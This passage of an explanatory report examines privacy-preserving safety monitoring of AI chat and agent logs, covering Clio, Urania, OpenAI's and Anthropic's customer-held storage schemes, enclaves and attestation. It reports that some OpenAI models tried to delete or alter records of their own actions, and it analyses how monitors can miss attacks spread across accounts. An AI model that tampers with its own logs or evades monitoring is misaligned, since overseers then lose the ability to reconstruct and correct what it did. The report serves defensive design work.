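3. **Summarise.** A model reads answers from each group and writes a title and description, such as "Preparing for medical tests".
4. **Filter.** Clio drops any group that has too few accounts or conversations, and a model checks the remaining descriptions for private details.

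Staff then browse the descriptions, arranged from broad topics to narrow ones. In a test on nearly 20,000 invented conversations, Clio recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy.

Clio can find misuse that looks harmless in any one conversation. Anthropic used it to discover a network of accounts that were sending similar prompts to produce search engine spam, then removed the accounts. This required tracing a group's description back to the accounts in it, which a few authorised staff can do during safety investigations. Clio therefore gives users less privacy if their group looks suspicious.

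Clio also does not replace the log, because it can only analyse stored conversations. Its filter removes the rare cases that a safety team may care about most. For example, if one user's mailbox contains a husband's threat to kill his wife, Clio will either drop the conversation as too unusual or file it under something like "Managing family correspondence".

The minimum group size is meant to hide each person among strangers, but this fails if an attacker wrote the other conversations in the group. *Cliopatra* (2026) tested an attack that plants chats resembling the target's, so that they land in the same group and bring it up to the minimum size. The planted chats also lead the summarising model to include the target's details in the group's description. The test used invented medical chats and an attacker who knew only the target's basic demographics and one symptom. By reading Clio's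 output, the attacker recovered the target's medical history in 39% of cases. With other models running the pipeline and an attacker who knew more, the rate came close to 100%. The model that checks descriptions for private details missed major leaks.

An outsider could use this attack only on summaries that Anthropic publishes, and only if Clio happened to analyse the planted chats and the target's chat together. These conditions make the attack harder, but Anthropic could not tell from the output whether anyone had succeeded.

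Plain counts can also reveal information about individuals. *Trajectory Recovery From Ash* (Xu and colleagues, 2017) started from tables that showed only how many phones were in each area at each time. People mostly stay put at night and move predictably by day, so the researchers could work out which people in successive counts were probably the same. They recovered individuals' movements with 73% to 91% accuracy.

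### Differential privacy

*Differential privacy* is a mathematical limit on how much a published result can depend on any one person. Suppose *M* is a procedure that turns a dataset into a result, and *D* and *D′* are two datasets that are identical except that one includes a particular person's data and the other doesn't. *M* is differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible results,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*]

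Including or leaving out one person's data can make any result at most e^ε times as likely. A smaller ε (epsilon) means more privacy. Many systems also allow a tiny probability, called δ (delta), that this limit fails.

The usual way to meet this definition is to add random noise. Suppose a provider wants to publish how many of its users asked about a certain clinic last month, and the true number is 40. An employer suspects, with 10% confidence, that one employee is among them. In the worst case, the employer already knows whether each of the other users asked. The table shows how much noise the provider would add on average, and how confident the employer could become after seeing the published number.

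| ε | Average error in the count | Employer's confidence, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 11% |
| 1 | 1 | 23% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 94% |

With ε at 5, the system would still qualify as differentially private, but the guarantee would be nearly worthless to the employee. People therefore learn very little about their privacy when a company advertises the method without giving its ε.

The limits also add up with each release. If the provider published the count every day for 30 days with ε at 0.1, the total could reach 3 for someone who asked every day, and the employer's confidence could rise to 69%. The mosaic theory's supporters worry about the same accumulation, but here the provider can calculate it and stop publishing when it reaches a set total. If the guarantee covers only a single conversation, it is ninety times weaker for someone with ninety conversations in the data.

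*Urania* (2025), by Google researchers, applies the method to chatbot records. It groups conversations by meaning, as Clio does, but adds noise when choosing the centres of the groups. It then takes a few keywords from each conversation, counts them within each group, adds noise to the counts and keeps the common ones. A model writes each group's description from those keywords without seeing the conversations. The model can't weaken the guarantee, because it has no other information about the users. Planted chats can't weaken it either, because the inequality holds whatever the rest of the dataset contains.

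The researchers tested an attack that tries to tell from the output whether a particular conversation was in the data. It scored an AUC of 0.53 against Urania, barely better than guessing, and 0.58 against an unprotected version modelled on Clio. The small gap mainly shows that this attack was weak. The main reason to trust Urania is the inequality, which also covers attacks nobody has thought of. Urania's summaries lose some detail, but model judges preferred them to the unprotected version's in up to 70% of comparisons.

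The same inequality stops a safety team from using such a system to catch a lone attacker. Suppose an alarm goes off 1% of the time when nobody is planning an attack. With ε at 1, adding one attacker can raise that to at most 2.7%. A larger increase would reveal more about one person than differential privacy allows. The limit weakens with each extra account, so five accounts working together could in principle raise the chance of an alarm to about 83%. Differential privacy therefore suits questions about trends and large campaigns, such as whether a new kind of fraud is spreading, but it can't be used to identify whom to investigate.

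### Private Safety Processing and Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

A program has to examine individual records to find individual attackers. After customers objected to Anthropic's 30-day rule, OpenAI and Anthropic both designed systems that let their monitoring programs keep examining these records without staff seeing them.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) introduced Private Safety Processing on 19 August. Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards two weeks later. The two systems differ mainly in how much they store.

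| | Private Safety Processing (OpenAI) | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Phased release since 22 September 2026 | Public beta since 23 November 2026 |
| What is stored | Exchanges that a monitor picks out, plus a sample of others | Prompts and outputs, which the monitor checks over a rolling window |
| Where | The customer's own cloud storage | The customer's own cloud storage |
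| What the AI company's staff learn | The category and severity of an alert | No conversation content, only what the customer reports back |
| Who can read a flagged exchange | The customer | The customer |

*What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a summary of OpenAI's developer guide by the consultancy Convective, describes OpenAI's storage system. The system encrypts each selected exchange and writes it to the customer's storage, where it expires after 30 days. The customer must not delete it sooner. OpenAI keeps an index of where each record is. If the customer manages its own encryption keys, OpenAI can't open the record with its own key alone.

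Anthropic's monitor looks for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, for stolen credentials, and for agents that exceed their instructions, for example by breaking into an internal database. When it finds a pattern, it creates a "Safety Case", which, according to Pogorelec, contains no prompts or responses. *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026) explains that the customer's security team then reviews the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic. If the customer reaches Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's managed service, the cloud provider runs the monitor and the data never leaves its systems.

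Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers even for customers with zero data retention, whose prompts and outputs it doesn't store. OpenAI's terms include a middle option called Private Retention. After written notice, OpenAI can make a customer ineligible for zero retention on some models and store that customer's conversations, encrypted, on its own infrastructure. Staff may not review them "unless required by applicable law". That exception suggests that OpenAI could decrypt the conversations if a court ordered it to. If so, the rule, not the encryption, is what prevents staff from reading them.

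In all these arrangements, the monitor itself must be able to read the conversations. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* makes this point against both companies, arguing that a promise that employees can't see the data is different from a promise that the company's software can't. The new systems change little for anyone who considers machine reading itself an intrusion. They partly address the concerns of people who object only to human reading, because they remove the AI company's reviewers but leave the customer's.

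### Isolated hardware and remote attestation

A customer that lets an AI company's monitor unlock its records must trust the monitor to do only what the company promised. Special hardware can reduce this need for trust.

Normally, whoever administers a computer can inspect any program running on it. A *trusted execution environment*, or enclave, is a protected area that the processor keeps separate from the rest of the machine. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory. *How Confidential Computing Works* explains that this prevents even an attacker with full administrative control from reading it.

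*Remote attestation* lets someone elsewhere check which program is running inside. In the clinic errand, it could work like this:

1. The customer stores the trajectory, including the sister's email, in encrypted form and keeps the key.
2. The AI company loads its monitor into an enclave. The processor computes a hash of the program and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
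3. The customer's system checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the version the customer approved.
4. If they match, the customer's system sends the decryption key to the enclave. If anyone has changed the program, the hash differs and the customer's system refuses.
5. The monitor reads the trajectory and sends out a flag or nothing.

Google has combined enclaves with differential privacy to study how people use its Recorder app. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali argues for using enclaves and attestation in safety monitoring because, unlike a written policy alone, they give customers guarantees that an auditor can check. Tetali leads this kind of work at OpenAI. But neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's announcement mentions attestation, so customers shouldn't assume they are getting it.

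The hardware also has weaknesses. In 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, in which someone with physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment could extract secret keys from leading manufacturers' enclaves, including keys used for attestation. With such a key, an attacker can make a tampered program look genuine. A cloud provider's own staff have physical access to its servers, and the enclave was partly meant to exclude them. Still, a physical attack takes more effort and leaves more evidence than opening a file, so enclaves would stop most casual browsing.

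Software around the enclave can also undo its protection. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* reports that the security firm Trail of Bits, in a review of Meta's Private Processing, found that a malicious server could identify users by giving each one a different encryption key. Apple publishes its keys in a public record, where anyone can see whether it has given one person a special key. But if the two companies that relay Apple's traffic conspired with Apple, they could identify a user and send that user's request to a compromised machine.

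### What the monitor can still find

Companies present these systems as a way to have both privacy and safety, and Anthropic calls its version "the best of both worlds". The claim is strongest for misuse inside a single company. If a thief uses one bank employee's stolen password to run an attack over three weeks, a monitor that checks the bank's own stored records can connect the steps as well as it could if the records were on Anthropic's servers.

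OpenAI's version may miss some of these attacks because it stores less. Suppose an attack consists of 20 requests, none suspicious enough for the monitor to flag, and the system samples 5% of ordinary traffic. On average it will store one of the 20. The chance that it stores at least two, the fewest that could show a pattern, is only about 26%. OpenAI could have the monitor flag exchanges on weaker suspicion, but the stored records would then come closer to a complete log.

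An attack spread over several customers is harder for Anthropic or OpenAI to find. Pogorelec cites an operation against roughly 50 organisations, in which one agent gave tasks to others and kept stolen credentials between sessions. If attackers ran something similar through ten customers' accounts, each customer's storage would hold a tenth of the evidence under a different key. Anthropic says detection requires comparing data across accounts, but it hasn't explained whether its monitor can compare different customers' accounts. OpenAI receives alerts from all its customers, but ten alerts for "cyber, medium severity" don't show whether one group is behind them.

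Brown and colleagues' system caught such campaigns by grouping similar requests from different users. A company could try to keep that ability by collecting only an embedding of each request centrally and leaving the text with the customer. But Morris and colleagues showed in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023) that a program could exactly recover 92% of short passages, of perhaps two dozen words each, from their embeddings. A central store of embeddings would therefore expose short prompts almost as much as a central store of their text. Comparing the requests inside an enclave would avoid this, but only if rival banks agreed to let one program unlock all their records.

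An analyst at Greyhound Research, quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), points out that any system that detects patterns over time has to remember something, and says the companies disagree about where the evidence is kept. OpenAI wants the customer to keep the case evidence while OpenAI keeps only the alert. In the analyst's view, the customer now has to do the investigating.

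### Whether anyone can reconstruct an incident

Handing the investigation to the customer works well when the customer is the victim. A bank's own security staff, for example, know whether an unusual request came from a fraudster or from an employee testing the bank's defences. They may also be legally allowed to read documents that an outside reviewer cannot.

Having the customer review the evidence works badly when the customer is responsible for the misuse, because the AI company is then asking a suspect to investigate and report on itself. The company can still suspend the account based on the alert, but it can't check whether the alert was right. A customer that wants to clear its name has to show OpenAI the conversations, so an innocent customer may have to give up its privacy to appeal.

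Time is another limit. If someone discovers a theft six weeks afterwards, records that expire after 30 days will be gone, unless the customer kept them longer or someone saved a copy after a flag. Under OpenAI's system, there may never have been a full record. An investigator who has only the exchange that the monitor flagged could learn that an agent emailed a client list to a stranger, but not which earlier instruction led it to do so.

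Some of OpenAI's models tried to delete or alter records of what they had done. An agent that manages a company's cloud account might have permission to change the storage that holds its own log. The customer can prevent this by keeping the log in a separate account that the agent can't reach. When the AI company held the log, it could set this up once for everyone, but now each customer has to get it right.

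For employees and the people who write to them, this arrangement means that flagged conversations are read by a colleague, who may work near the user, instead of a stranger. Banks and hospitals asked for it to protect their own and their clients' secrets, which is a different aim from protecting their employees' privacy.

### What a flag gives away

A flag that leaves the enclave still discloses some information. If it attaches a label such as "possible self-harm" to a particular account and time, the AI company learns the most sensitive fact in the conversation without seeing any of the text. An alert that names only an organisation with 5,000 employees reveals much less about any of them.

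The flag can also lead others to the conversation. Police who obtain OpenAI's index would learn that a record exists, which customer holds it and roughly when someone wrote it. They could then take a warrant to a customer they might not otherwise have known to ask.

Limiting each flag to a category and a severity protects users only if the AI company can't repeatedly change what the monitor checks for. Each yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, but 20 answers can distinguish about a million possibilities. An engineer who could rewrite the monitor's instructions and rerun it on the same stored conversations could ask whether a user had mentioned a clinic, then whether it treated cancer, then whether the appointment was on a Tuesday. The engineer would learn the user's diagnosis even though the monitor never output a sentence. A company can guard against this by limiting how often the monitor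 may check the same records and requiring approval for each new category.

### Who checks the monitor's rules

Attestation proves that an approved program is running, but someone still has to decide whether to approve it. If the approved version copies every mention of a trade union into its alerts, the hash will still match and the customer's system will release the key. Attestation also misses changes to the monitor's written instructions if the hash covers only its code.

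*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* noted in September that neither company had disclosed its exact criteria for unsafe activity or published an independent audit of its design. OpenAI has since published a technical white paper that helps customers understand the design. Keeping the criteria partly secret makes sense, because an attacker who could read them would know what to avoid.

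A company could keep the monitor's code and instructions secret from the public and still let someone check them. An independent auditor would read them and sign the hash of the version it approved. Customers' systems would release their keys only to a version with that signature. The company would also publish every signed hash, so that it couldn't secretly run a different monitor on one customer's records. The auditor wouldn't see any conversations, and customers would see their own but not the monitor's rules.

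Updates are the main difficulty. When a new kind of attack appears, a safety team may want to change the monitor within hours, and Tetali lists software updates, incidents and appeals among the unsolved problems with these designs. The company could make an emergency change without the auditor's signature if it told customers and the change expired after a few days. Some customers would refuse to release their keys to an unsigned version, and the company would have to decide whether to keep serving them unmonitored.
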